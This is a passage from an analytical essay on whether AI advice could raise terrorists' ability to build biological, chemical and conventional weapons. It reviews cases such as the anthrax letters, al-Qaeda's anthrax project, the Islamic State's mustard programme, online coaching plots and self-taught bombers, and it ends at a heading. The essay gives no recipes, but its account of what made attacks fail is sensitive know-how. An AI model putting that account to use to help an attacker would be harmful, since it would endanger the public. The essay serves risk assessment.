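A commercial laboratory with hundreds of scientists sometimes had to call Ivins with questions about anthrax that nobody on its staff could answer. He was already the kind of expert that AI companies worry a model might imitate. Perfect advice could also add at most two successes in ten attempts for an attacker who would succeed eight times without help, which leaves him far less room to improve than a novice who would succeed once in a hundred.

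Most experts are far below that limit, however. Righetti assumes that about 20 percent of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory today, compared with 1 percent of science graduates. In his scenario, an AI coach raises these figures to 40 and 11 percent. The graduates' chances rise elevenfold while the biologists' only double, but the average biologist gains more percentage points, 20 compared with 10. Because there are so many more graduates, about two million of them would gain the ability, compared with 30,000 biologists. These figures are assumptions, and the ten-point rise among graduates is how Righetti defines the scenario.

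The claim that insiders gain less is therefore true of someone like Ivins, who worked on the organism he knew best, but less true of trained people in general, who are beginners in many fields outside their own. Endo might have gained more from a good adviser than Ivins or a complete novice, because he had some training and a laboratory but the wrong specialism. This supports Moulange's view that moderately skilled attackers deserve more attention.

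Limits on what an AI model will answer offer little protection against an insider who already has everything he needs. Employers and colleagues have a better chance of stopping him. According to an NTI account of a talk by the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten, Ivins put question marks beside questions about mental illness on clearance forms, and nobody followed up. Bunn and Sagan, in *Insider Threats*, describe cognitive and organisational biases that lead even high-security institutions to play down the danger from trusted staff.

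### Raising what an expert can do

The argument so far compares people's chances of completing an attack that experts can already carry out. AI might also let an expert attempt something that no one can now do alone. Righetti separates this possibility from the spread of existing skills. His analysis focuses mostly on that spread, so he suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk. In his most relevant scenario, AI helps to identify a virus capable of causing an epidemic, which he says even experts would struggle to do. Adding that ability to the coaching more than triples his central estimate of expected deaths.

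Even a complete record of past attacks could not settle this objection, because no past attacker had such help. The record is evidence only about how many experts would want to use that help. Neither the Oregon group nor, as far as anyone can tell, the sender of the letters needed a deadlier weapon to achieve their aims. The ability to make one would matter most if a skilled person wanted mass death for its own sake. Aum's leaders wanted that, and they had a trained virologist.

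## Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State: chemical and biological programmes

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. Al-Qaeda, the jihadist network that Osama bin Laden then led from Afghanistan, had been working on chemical and biological weapons since at least 1999 but had no usable weapon. The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, got further. It made a chemical weapon and fired it at a town, but killed nearly all its victims with guns and explosives. Both organisations could kill on a large scale, so general incompetence is a poor explanation for their limited success with chemical and biological weapons.

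### What al-Qaeda's leaders wanted

In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a "religious duty". Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's investigation of al-Qaeda's programmes after 2001, thinks bin Laden meant it. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), he writes that the leaders themselves ran the search for a nuclear bomb and for anthrax, which they wanted for attacks on the scale of 11 September. Local cells experimented with crude poisons, and the leaders often learned of their plans late. Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, cancelled one cell's plan to release poison gas in the New York subway for "something better".

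Mowatt-Larssen argues that al-Qaeda started with a target and looked for the best way to destroy it. Analysts often assume that terrorists will use the easiest weapons first, but on his account al-Qaeda's leaders could have carried out small chemical attacks at any time and didn't think them worth the trouble.

Their public statements suggest a different aim, deterrence. In a 2001 interview bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons "as a deterrent". *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that Saif al-Adel, now al-Qaeda's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that possessing such weapons was essential but that their use would depend on the enemy. A group that wants a deterrent can benefit from bluffing, so these statements are weak evidence that al-Qaeda was planning an attack. The anthrax project is better evidence because al-Qaeda kept it secret, and a weapon can't deter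 enemies who don't know about it.

### The anthrax project

Al-Qaeda's leaders began their chemical and biological weapons project after reading Western books and articles. In April 1999 Zawahiri wrote to the network's military chief, Muhammad Atif, that they had noticed these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Zawahiri believed such warnings, which Asahara had dismissed as a trick.

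*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reconstructs what followed, using captured letters, files on two computers that a journalist bought in Kabul, and interviews with intelligence officers. Zawahiri and Atif gave their chemical and biological project the code name "Yogurt" and a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Qaeda could probably have afforded more, since according to Harmouch it had paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan earlier in the decade. Its leaders may have cared less about biological weapons than about a nuclear bomb, or they may have believed the warnings that biological weapons were cheap.

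Zawahiri thought that hiring a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". He found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council, who travelled to Europe in search of a dangerous strain of anthrax. Rauf failed to get one and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri was unhappy with Rauf's results and attitude, and dropped him in 2000.

His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. He had also helped with the plot against the United States by hosting the hijackers' first operational meeting at his flat in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, according to an extract from the memoirs of former CIA director George Tenet in Scoop's *Excerpt*. Sufaat called himself the "CEO" of the anthrax programme and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar.

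Accounts of what Sufaat achieved there conflict. Harmouch writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains, and that Sufaat briefed al-Qaeda's leaders on work he described as successful. Seven years earlier, Leitenberg (2018) had concluded in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* that the group never had a strain that could cause disease. He describes Sufaat as a medical technician who had tested blood and urine for the army, was unqualified for the job and "achieved nothing". US teams reported traces of anthrax bacteria in several houses in Afghanistan, but these do not prove that anyone had a usable weapon. Leitenberg's account seems more likely because Sufaat, like Aum's scientists, had an obvious reason to impress his superiors.

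The American-led invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Sufaat moved to Pakistan and then Indonesia, where a colleague's relative who worked at a microbiology institute refused to help him. Malaysian police arrested him that December, before they knew about his role in the programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *Al Qaeda’s Anthrax Program Was A Threat Too*.

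According to Leitenberg, al-Qaeda's project failed to obtain a microbe that could hurt anyone, which is probably where Aum's failed too. Pita and Gunaratna think the most characteristic feature of al-Qaeda's project was its repeated failure to recruit scientists with access to collections of microbes. An AI adviser might have made up for some of the education Sufaat lacked, but it could not have given him that access, which Ivins had through his job.

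### Does intent equal capability?

In *Does Intent Equal Capability?*, Salama and Hansell (2005) concluded that al-Qaeda's ability fell well short of its wishes. They found that most reports of its work with CBRN weapons were uncorroborated. The better reports showed that members had studied chemical agents and tested poisons on animals, but had not turned them into weapons. Al-Qaeda would have needed a lot of outside help to make a biological or nuclear weapon, and Salama and Hansell thought it more likely to use conventional weapons in unconventional ways.

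Minor cases can also be exaggerated. In January 2003 British police arrested six men in London and announced that their flat contained traces of the poison ricin. Media around the world reported the news. It emerged at the trial two years later that the flat had contained no ricin, and the jury acquitted four of the defendants.

A similar case is a 2004 plot in Jordan, where the authorities stopped trucks that a network led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi had prepared for an attack in Amman. Harmouch describes the plot as nearly a mass-casualty chemical attack, with 20 tons of industrial toxins. Leitenberg, who obtained the Jordanian government's list of what was on the trucks, says they held a very large amount of explosives and very little poison. An analyst who accepted the first reports would overestimate how often terrorists had come close to success. Even an accurate count would include people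 with very different aims, such as bombers who add some poison to a truck of explosives and someone trying to start an epidemic.

Zarqawi's followers, who became al-Qaeda in Iraq, did carry out chemical attacks. Between October 2006 and June 2007 they set off about 20 vehicle bombs containing chlorine. One incident exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas. But Strack (2017) notes in *The Evolution of the Islamic State’s Chemical Weapons Efforts* that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than ordinary explosives would have been. The campaign stopped after the arrest of a leading figure.

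### What Mosul provided

In June 2014 the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and its university. *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a factsheet by UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes, reports that the group's scientists took over laboratories, equipment and stocks of chemicals there. It also reports that they developed at least eight toxic substances, tested some of them on prisoners to find the lethal dose, and turned at least two into weapons.

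The Islamic State could recruit far more openly than Aum or al-Qaeda had. It advertised for scientists and attracted people from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Hundreds of people worked on the chemical programme. The committee in charge had more than $1 million a month for all the group's weapons and ammunition, and the chemical programme's share is unknown.

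The staff were less capable than these numbers suggest. Some had reportedly worked on Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons in the 1980s, but Strack thinks they were probably junior. Leitenberg attributes the work mainly to a single French national. The staff mainly made low-grade sulphur mustard, a blistering agent that armies used in the First World War. There is no public evidence that they made a nerve agent such as the sarin Tsuchiya made for Aum.

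A UN investigator called the Islamic State's chemical programme "the most sophisticated programme developed by non-State actors so far". This is fair of the weapons, since no other non-state group had made a banned chemical agent and fired it in rockets and mortar shells, but Aum Shinrikyo's chemistry was more advanced.

The programme depended on Mosul. Strack credits it to secure territory, the city's laboratories, and the chemicals at industrial sites under the group's control. Iraqi forces cut Mosul off in late 2016, and 11 of the 13 chemical attacks he records for 2017 took place there. After the group lost the city that summer, he found no further attacks up to October, when he was writing. The group apparently had no other production site. In *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, a master's thesis comparing the group with Aum, Lucey (2021) also identifies a safe haven as one of the two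 most important factors, along with a willingness to change technical approach.

The Islamic State did much less with biology. *Journalists Got Their Hands on an Islamic State Computer* (Noble, 2014) reports that a member's laptop held a 19-page document on biological weapons. The laptop's owner had studied chemistry and physics at two Tunisian universities. UN investigators later found that the group had considered anthrax, but they had no evidence that it had used any biological agent. Cases like this, in which someone with a relevant education has dangerous information but no known attack follows, are typical of the historical record.

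### Many attacks, few deaths

Counts of the Islamic State's chemical attacks differ widely. UN News reports at least 13 in Iraq and 35 more that investigators had not confirmed. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018), in *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, put the total for Iraq and Syria at about 37, and Strack at 76 or more. Strack's figure comes from local news and social media, and he says many of the incidents lack independent confirmation. Leitenberg suspects exaggeration, because both the Islamic State and the Syrian government gained from reports that the group had used gas. Inspectors did confirm some cases. For example, the international chemical weapons watchdog established that the group used mustard agent in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

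The Islamic State's best-documented chemical attack took place on 8 March 2016 in Taza Khurmatu, a small, mostly Shia Turkmen town in northern Iraq. The group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, personally ordered it "with the purpose of causing as many casualties as possible". His forces fired 42 projectiles, at least 27 of which contained mustard agent. Two children died, and thousands of people sought treatment. The confirmed death toll of the entire chemical programme is lower than that of a single shooting three months later, when a man with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in the Islamic State's name at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida.

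The toll was low partly because the group's mustard agent was poor, it made little of it, and its rockets and shells delivered it inefficiently. Binder and colleagues add that the group used chemicals almost entirely on or near battlefields, often to slow an advancing enemy. Many of the targets were therefore soldiers, and an attack could succeed by frightening them without killing anyone.

Air strikes also damaged the programme. In February 2016 US forces captured Suleiman Daoud al-Afari, one of its leading figures, and what he told them led to strikes on people and production sites. But his capture and the information he gave did not stop the programme at once. The attack on Taza Khurmatu came only weeks after he was captured, and the number of recorded attacks peaked in April.

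### How much the leaders cared

Binder and colleagues doubt that the Islamic State's leaders fully supported the programme. They found no mention of chemicals in the group's magazines and newsletter in the days after 16 chemical incidents, although these publications celebrated even minor operations. The programme may have been the pet project of a few members. They also found no chemical device in a survey of 77 terrorist incidents abroad linked to the Islamic State between May 2014 and January 2017.

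UN investigators later reached nearly the opposite view. Their head, Christian Ritscher, told the Security Council in December 2021 that the programme was "a strategic priority implemented in line with a long-term vision". The group's records show that Baghdadi authorised the use of chemical weapons and approved bonuses for the soldiers who used them. The authorities may have stopped four attempted chemical attacks in Baghdad in summer 2016.

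Ritscher's team was building criminal cases, which gave it a reason to stress planning and intent. Even so, payroll files and orders are better evidence than a magazine's failure to mention the weapons. Baghdadi evidently wanted the weapons used, but it is less clear that he thought them worth boasting about. The group may have feared that its own supporters would object.

### Coaching from a distance

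In July 2017 two brothers in Sydney failed to get a bomb onto a passenger flight. Their Islamic State controller in Syria then told them how to build a device to release poison gas. Australian police arrested them and said they had been "a mile and a half away" from making a working device. Binder and colleagues think the controller was probably improvising and may not have had orders from superiors.

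In June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne whom Islamic State contacts had coached online. He had made ricin, apparently the first jihadist in a Western country to do so, but had not attacked anyone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of ‘More Sophisticated’ IS-inspired Attacks* reports that US intelligence had warned Germany about his online purchases and that someone had also called a public anti-terrorism hotline. A court later convicted him. The Investigative Project on Terrorism's *German Ricin Bomb Plot Conviction* says that committed people with some technical knowledge can make ricin fairly easily, and that the main difficulty is killing large numbers of people with it.

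These plots resemble the trial that Karnofsky proposed, in which a human expert advises novices by text, but they had no control group, and nobody outside the Islamic State knows how good the advisers were. The brothers in Sydney never got a working device. The man in Cologne attracted attention twice before he could attack, but he had completed production, so remote advice can apparently take a novice through at least one technical stage.

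### The same groups at their best

Al-Qaeda's 11 September attack required money, trained pilots, years of secrecy and four hijackings on one morning. Mowatt-Larssen points out that analysts who judged plots by their difficulty would probably have dismissed this one beforehand. The Islamic State was similarly capable with drones. From early 2017 it systematically used small commercial drones to drop explosives on troops several kilometres behind the front line, and it showed off the drones in its propaganda.

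These successes show that both groups could do some technical work well, but not all the skills involved transfer to biology. Flight schools teach beginners openly, with instructors who correct their mistakes. A drone crew can see within seconds whether a bomb has hit. Sufaat had no experienced teacher, as far as anyone knows, and people growing bacteria in secret don't get such quick feedback, as Aum had found. Al-Qaeda had the patience and self-control that many lone actors lack, but it still couldn't get past the early stages of its biological work.

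### Too hard, or not worth the trouble?

One explanation for this gap is that the weapons were too difficult to make. If so, leaders who really wanted them should have invested heavily and still failed. Al-Qaeda failed after spending only a few thousand dollars, so its case is a poor test. The Islamic State is a better one because it had about three years, a university and hundreds of staff, yet it produced only a weak version of sulfur mustard, a century-old weapon. Its failure to go further suggests that biological weapons and nerve agents were difficult to make.

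The other explanation is that the leaders sensibly preferred what already worked. The Islamic State's behaviour fits this fairly well. Drones frightened and delayed enemy soldiers much as gas did, and Strack notes that they were cheaper and easier to use, and did not need specialists, who were scarce and attracted air strikes. Al-Qaeda's behaviour fits less well, because its leaders wanted a spectacular result and accepted a lot of risk to get it. They turned down a subway attack that they might have been able to carry out, and they chose hijacked airliners as weapons although no group had used them on anything like that scale.

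The two explanations fit al-Qaeda best when combined. Its leaders wanted biological and nuclear weapons, which it could not obtain, and the chemical weapons it could make were too small to interest them. The Islamic State found weak chemical weapons useful, at least until it had a better alternative.

Harmouch rejects both explanations. She argues that al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability, and that relentless counter-terrorism stopped it. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, who gives most of the credit to the CIA and the National Security Agency. Morell is not a neutral judge, but the pressure was real. Soldiers ended the work in Kandahar and Mosul, and CBS News reports that a British spy, Aimen Dean, had been inside al-Qaeda's chemical programme. Pressure also makes difficult work harder. John Parachini of the research organisation RAND said in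 2008 that al-Qaeda was too constrained to bring together the equipment and experts it needed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD*.

Pressure does not fully explain al-Qaeda's past failures, because the group spent more than two years in Afghanistan before the invasion without getting close to a biological weapon. But if Harmouch is even partly right, those failures are less reassuring now. She reports that al-Qaeda had set up as many as eight new training camps in Afghanistan by 2024, while American officials admit they can see less of what happens there. Her evidence of renewed intent comes largely from books and statements by senior members. In one, published in 2022, the late Abu Muhammad al-Masri urged jihadist groups to place skilled young people in leading universities. Recruits with that training could do more with AI advice than novices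 could.

Terrorists who prefer conventional weapons might switch if the alternatives became easier. Suppose a group can choose between a bombing with a one-in-two chance of killing 50 people and a biological attack with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 1,000. The expected tolls are 25 and 10 deaths, so the group would choose the bomb if it wanted to kill as many people as possible. If AI tripled the biological attack's chance of success, its expected toll would rise to 30, and the group would switch entirely to biological attacks. The expected toll per attack would rise only from 25 to 30, because the group would have given up bombing, but 97 attacks in a hundred would now fail and the other three would each kill 1,000 people.

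## Self-taught makers of bombs and guns

Long before AI systems could answer questions, publishers, extremist groups and hobbyists had released instructions for building bombs and guns, in print and online, where anyone could find them. Most readers never tried to build one. The results for those who did ranged from a fire inside a car to the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people.

The history of these manuals shows what can happen when instructions become easy to get but practice remains hard to get. Bombs are an imperfect precedent for biological weapons, though, because a bomb-maker who tests his work gets the quick feedback that Aum's biologists lacked.

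### A century of manuals

*Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP's Inspire and ISIS' Rumiyah* (Reed and Ingram, 2017) traces modern weapons manuals to anarchist groups of the late 1800s. The people who bombed Haymarket Square in Chicago in 1886 allegedly used one such manual. William Powell wrote the best-known American manual, *The Anarchist Cookbook* (1971), as a teenager. He later asked for it to go out of print, but by then people were copying and imitating it online.

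In the 1990s, al-Qaeda began to write down what it taught in its Afghan camps. After it lost the camps in 2001, training courses and then videos appeared on jihadist websites. *The Internet* (Stenersen, 2008) described this material as a "resource bank" that sympathisers largely ran for themselves, rather than a training camp organised from above.

In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language magazine that urged readers to attack the countries they lived in. Two Americans, Samir Khan and Anwar al-Awlaki, created it. The editors were trying to convince readers as well as train them. Most issues contained practical instructions, but on only a handful of their 40 to 50 pages. The chief editor mocked Western governments for worrying only about the instructions. Reed and Ingram think he had a point, because instructions are of little use to someone who has not yet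 accepted the reasons for an attack.

### Techne and mētis

The political scientist Michael Kenney (2008), in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, asked how terrorists learn their trade. In 2007 he interviewed 88 people in Britain and Spain, including police officers, intelligence officials, journalists, Islamic activists and several militants. He used two Greek words to describe what they told him. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which a teacher can write down as steps. Mētis is the skill and cunning that people gain by doing something repeatedly in a particular place.

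Shooting takes both knowledge and practice. A student can learn in a classroom how a pistol works, a former US counter-terrorism agent told Kenney, "but you still have to go to the range." Making bombs takes more of both. Among the people Kenney interviewed, those who thought terrorism was easy tended to talk about shootings, while those who thought it was hard talked about explosives.

Mētis overlaps with tacit knowledge but also includes familiarity with a place and its people. In a later article for the National Institute of Justice, Kenney gives the example of two veteran jihadists whom al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the 11 September attack. They had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled even to rent a flat in California. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years. Some of the men who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 were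 drug dealers, and the group got explosives through their criminal contacts instead of making its own.

Kenney also doubted that the technical instructions available online were any good. He spent most of a day going through several manuals with an explosives expert who advised the British and American governments. The expert called many of the recipes "absolute rubbish" and said that four or five failed for every one that worked. He thought a competent person could build something dangerous from the accurate recipes, but that a novice would find this very difficult because he could not recognise the mistakes. Anyone who could recognise them would have little need for the manual. Kenney warns that the sample was small.

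Practice would help a novice, but it is risky. A test may alert neighbours or the police, but a bomb-maker who skips it may fail during the attack. Some groups let trainees fire a weapon or set off a device only at the very end of a course, which protects the group but leaves the trainees no time to learn from their errors. When suicide attackers die, whatever they have learned is lost.

*A critical analysis of the role of the internet* (Holbrook, 2015) uses court papers to reconstruct a British case that fits this account well. Two men planning to attack Jewish targets had downloaded a huge collection of manuals as well as *Inspire*, but they still couldn't get past the early stages and began typing basic questions into a search engine, which led them to hobbyists' pages. When they were arrested, the traces of their experiments were more than three weeks old. They had also read advice on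 avoiding surveillance, but their satellite navigation device still held a record of their trips to possible targets. The police discovered the plot only because someone had called them to the house about something else.

However, Kenney's distinction is easy to apply after the event, because one can infer a maker's mētis from whether his bomb worked. Much of the evidence is officials' opinions, and Kenney lists some exceptions. Bombers in Casablanca in 2003 and Cairo in 2005 reportedly built working devices from downloaded instructions. He describes the impact of such bombs as limited, although by his own count the Casablanca attacks killed 45 people.

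### Eight attacks

The table compares four attacks in which homemade weapons fully or partly failed with four in which they worked. The death counts exclude the attackers.

| Attack | Preparation | Relevant experience | Help from others | Outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbine High School, 1999 | About a year | Small homemade bombs | Two attackers; acquaintances helped them get guns | Main bombs failed; the attackers used guns | 13 that day, none from bombs |
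| London and Glasgow, 2007 | Several months | Medicine and engineering | Two attackers | Car bombs failed | 0 |
| Times Square, New York, 2010 | About three months | A few days of explosives training | Money and training from the Pakistani Taliban | Car bomb failed | 0 |
| Halle, Germany, 2019 | Several years, on and off | Short military service | Worked alone | Guns jammed; the synagogue door held | 2 |
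| Oklahoma City, 1995 | About seven months | Army service | One main accomplice | Bomb worked | 168 |
| Oslo and Utøya, 2011 | Months, including two making explosives | No known training | Worked alone | Bomb worked; a mass shooting followed | 8 from the bomb, 69 at Utøya |
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | A few months | No known training | Two brothers | Bombs worked | 3 from the bombs |
| Shinzo Abe, Japan, 2022 | More than a year | About three years in the navy | Worked alone | Gun worked | 1 |

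Patience does not distinguish the two groups. The Columbine attackers prepared for about a year and the Halle attacker for longer, while the Boston brothers needed only a few months. Patience did matter in Oslo. Anders Behring Breivik claimed in his diary that he spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying instructions before starting, though he may have wanted to look diligent. Stenersen (2013), in *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'*, concludes that an attack like his takes high motivation, patience and intelligence.

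Practice is a better explanation. Stenersen reports that Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, had experimented on an abandoned farm. Breivik and Tetsuya Yamagami, who shot former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe, also tested their weapons beforehand. The 2007 attackers were well educated, but Kenney judges that they lacked experience and expertise in building bombs. He contrasts them with the petty criminals who killed 52 people on London's trains and a bus in 2005, after two of them had trained in Pakistan.

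Some attackers failed despite hands-on training or practice. Faisal Shahzad, the Times Square attacker, had been trained by an experienced group, yet according to Scientific American's *The Five Myths of Terrorism* he "managed merely to burn the inside" of his car. A few days of training may have been too little, or what he learned in Pakistan may not have transferred to the United States. The Columbine attackers had practised too, but only on much smaller bombs. Aum also struggled to scale up when it tried to turn Tsuchiya's laboratory work into a factory process.

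The Boston bombers are the clearest example of people successfully using published instructions. The surviving brother, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, admitted that they had used information from the magazine *Inspire*, according to START, a terrorism research consortium. But federal prosecutors argued in 2014 that the brothers would have found it difficult to build the bombs without training or help. Nobody has publicly identified a helper.

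Working alone makes an attack easier to keep secret, but leaves the attacker with nobody to point out his mistakes. Breivik rented a farm where he could work for weeks unobserved, and he had no accomplice who might inform on him. McVeigh had Terry Nichols, a friend from the army, who could catch his mistakes. But accomplices can also share the same errors, as the attackers at Columbine and in London did.

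A weapon's success also seems to depend on what the attacker wants from it. Yamagami wanted to kill one man at close range and needed his gun to work only briefly. The Halle attacker hoped to kill a whole congregation, so he needed weapons that would keep working.

Luck also affected the outcomes. Abe's guards did not react in time after the first shot missed. In Halle, a locked door protected about 50 people in the synagogue, and the attacker killed two people nearby. If the door had given way, the attack might now be a famous example of what a self-taught gunsmith can do, even with his guns jamming just as often.

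Guns killed many more people than homemade bombs did at Columbine and in Breivik's attacks in Norway, so a count of deaths per attack would attribute many deaths to bomb-making that it did not cause. Still, Breivik's bomb killed eight people and drew the attention of the police to Oslo, so *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, goes too far in treating it as almost irrelevant to his death toll.

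### Did the instructions increase the danger?

There is very little evidence on whether publishing instructions made attacks more common or more deadly. The closest attempt at a test is Zekulin's *From Inspire to Rumiyah*, which compares the tactics recommended in jihadist magazines with 166 plots and attacks by home-grown Islamists in 14 Western democracies. Some of the tactics appeared in plots or attacks after publication, but often only after a long time. Zekulin concludes that the instructions did not appeal to readers when they came out.

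*Inspire* could influence attacks long after publication, because old issues stay online. The Boston Marathon bombers acted almost three years after the magazine first appeared. Even if readers had copied a tactic immediately, that would not have shown that the magazine caused additional attacks, since they might have attacked anyway with a different weapon.

Long-term trends in the United States suggest that access to instructions is not the main influence on the number of bombings. *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) cites a count of 2,500 bombings in an 18-month stretch of 1971 and 1972, or nearly 1,700 a year. *The Anarchist Cookbook* was new then, and the wave of bombings had started before it was published. For 2009 to 2024, when instructions were easy to find online, the paper identifies 110 terrorism-related cases,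 about seven a year. The second count is much narrower, because it covers only people who faced federal charges and had a clear ideological motive, but the gap is large enough to show that other factors mattered far more. Bombings might have fallen further if nobody had put manuals online.

The most direct argument that access to information makes attacks deadlier comes from *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense. In it, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, compares the Oklahoma City and Boston bombings and writes that "superior access to information led to a much deadlier result." But McVeigh prepared his attack in 1994 and 1995, when few people used the web, so he had access to far less information than the Tsarnaev brothers. He did have military experience, a capable accomplice and a much more ambitious plan. The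 comparison supports Brobst's broader point that knowledge and planning affect the death toll, but gives little reason to think that wider access to information produces more attacks like McVeigh's.

McVeigh's reading may have affected his motives more than his technique. Reed and Ingram point to *The Turner Diaries*, a white supremacist novel from 1978. Attacks inspired by it have killed more than 200 people, most of them in Oklahoma City. The novel contains practical detail, but they argue that it also shaped how McVeigh saw the world. If they are right, studying only the technical content would miss most of the book's effect.

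Instructions can also help the police. Salon (2015) describes how American prosecutors came to use collections of weapons manuals as evidence that a defendant was about to act. Some people may therefore have gone to prison partly because they owned a manual that had helped them. Nobody appears to have estimated how this compares with the harm the manuals did.

### Advisers before AI

Some people have tried to give learners what a manual can't, which is answers to their questions. In April 2011 a member of a jihadist forum started an explosives course for beginners, set homework and replied to questions. He said he was passing on lessons from a more senior instructor. Stenersen followed the course and found that its discussion thread had more than 19,000 views by November, but only 58 members ever posted in it and six submitted answers to the exam. The course ended after a month and ten lessons,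 when the organiser disappeared.

Stenersen thinks such courses mainly help people who lack the patience to do their own research and don't know where to start. An AI model could offer the same help to far more people and would not disappear after a month. But few of those who looked at the free course did any of the work, and a more reliable teacher might not have changed that.

The Islamic State later coached individuals through private messages, as in the plots in Sydney and Cologne. Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, writing in CTC Sentinel (2017), a journal published at the US military academy, counted 14 cases of terrorist-related activity in the United States involving such online contacts and called the method a "game changer". The political scientist John Mueller replied in the same journal that the results were mostly poor. In the seven American attack plots he examined,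 the only people who died were attackers. In India, coaches worked with one small group for 17 months and supplied materials and a video, but the group could not make a working explosive.

Mueller blames the coaches as well as the people they advised, because the coaches could not see whom they were dealing with, did not know the local area and often gave bad advice. In five of the seven American plots, the attacker was also talking to an FBI informant or undercover agent. An AI model shares some of these weaknesses, since it depends on what the user reports. But it may have better technical knowledge than a coach in Syria, and a user who consults it does not have to look for an accomplice in public.

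### Which failures might an adviser have changed?

Good advice would probably help most where attackers could not judge the quality of their information. Kenney's expert estimated that only one recipe in five or six works. If so, an adviser who could reliably identify a working recipe would make a novice five or six times as likely to start with one as if he had picked at random. The novice would still need to carry out the instructions, and the advice would improve his overall chance of success less if he would eventually have found a working recipe anyway.

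The two men in Holbrook's case are the most obvious candidates to benefit from better advice, because they were already asking basic questions and getting scattered answers. Better answers might have helped them get further, though Holbrook thinks they also lacked resolve. The London and Glasgow attackers had more education and went through with their plan. If they failed because they did not understand the limits of their design, an expert might have warned them. Advice would have helped less if their main problem was a lack of manual skill.

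Shahzad's expert teachers were in Pakistan while he was building the bomb. He might have gained more from an adviser he could consult throughout the work than from a few days of lessons months earlier. The Columbine attackers had some basic experience and a year to ask questions, so they might also have benefited from such an adviser. Better advice could have led to many more deaths, since they meant their bombs to kill hundreds of people.

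Halle is a more doubtful case. An adviser might have warned the attacker that his guns were unreliable, but could not have given him a gunsmith's manual skill. The attacker also said he wanted to prove that homemade weapons worked, so he might have rejected advice to use anything else. As with Aum's leaders, his attachment to a particular kind of weapon contributed to the result.

Advice on making weapons would not have saved plotters whom the police had already found. In Benda and Doctor's 110 cases, the authorities foiled about 80 percent of the plots, 11 percent succeeded, and 9 percent failed for technical or operational reasons. Advice that prevented all of the technical and operational failures would have almost doubled the success rate, from 11 to 20 percent. The true effect could be larger if advice also drew in new attackers or helped plotters stay hidden, and smaller if plotters'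 questions gave them away. We can learn little about skill from many of the foiled plots. In Portland in 2010, for example, the FBI arrested a man who had tried to set off a fake car bomb that undercover agents had built for him.

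## What counts of attacks show about intent, skill and death tolls

People who write about terrorism return to the same few cases, such as Aum and the anthrax letters, partly because those cases are unusual. Researchers have also counted thousands of attacks and plots to measure how often plotters obtain a weapon, how often they kill anyone, and how much of the harm comes from the largest attacks. But these counts include only plots that somebody noticed and wrote about, which affects nearly every figure.

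### How the datasets were built

START maintains the Global Terrorism Database, which covers every kind of weapon. The database's definition of terrorism, quoted in START's *T2V Data Codebook*, includes actual and threatened violence by people outside government who pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear. The database may not include plots that the police foiled or the plotters gave up.

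Much of the statistical work on death tolls uses an older list from RAND and a memorial institute set up after the Oklahoma City bombing. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) describes the list, which by June 2006 held 28,445 attacks since 1968. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 take up three entries. Before 1998, the list left out most attacks that involved only one country.

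START also keeps a database of CBRN plots and attacks by non-state actors. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an early version with 517 events from 1990 to 2017, and the total had reached 593 by 2024 (Binder, 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). The researchers use only public sources and do not interview investigators or attackers. Unlike many lists of attacks, theirs includes plots that people abandoned or the police stopped, so researchers can calculate a success rate. The database covers only ideologically motivated events (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014, *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*). It therefore excludes some prominent cases, including four of the five attacks with toxins on US presidents since 2012, because those four were plainly criminal.

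### Most attacks kill nobody

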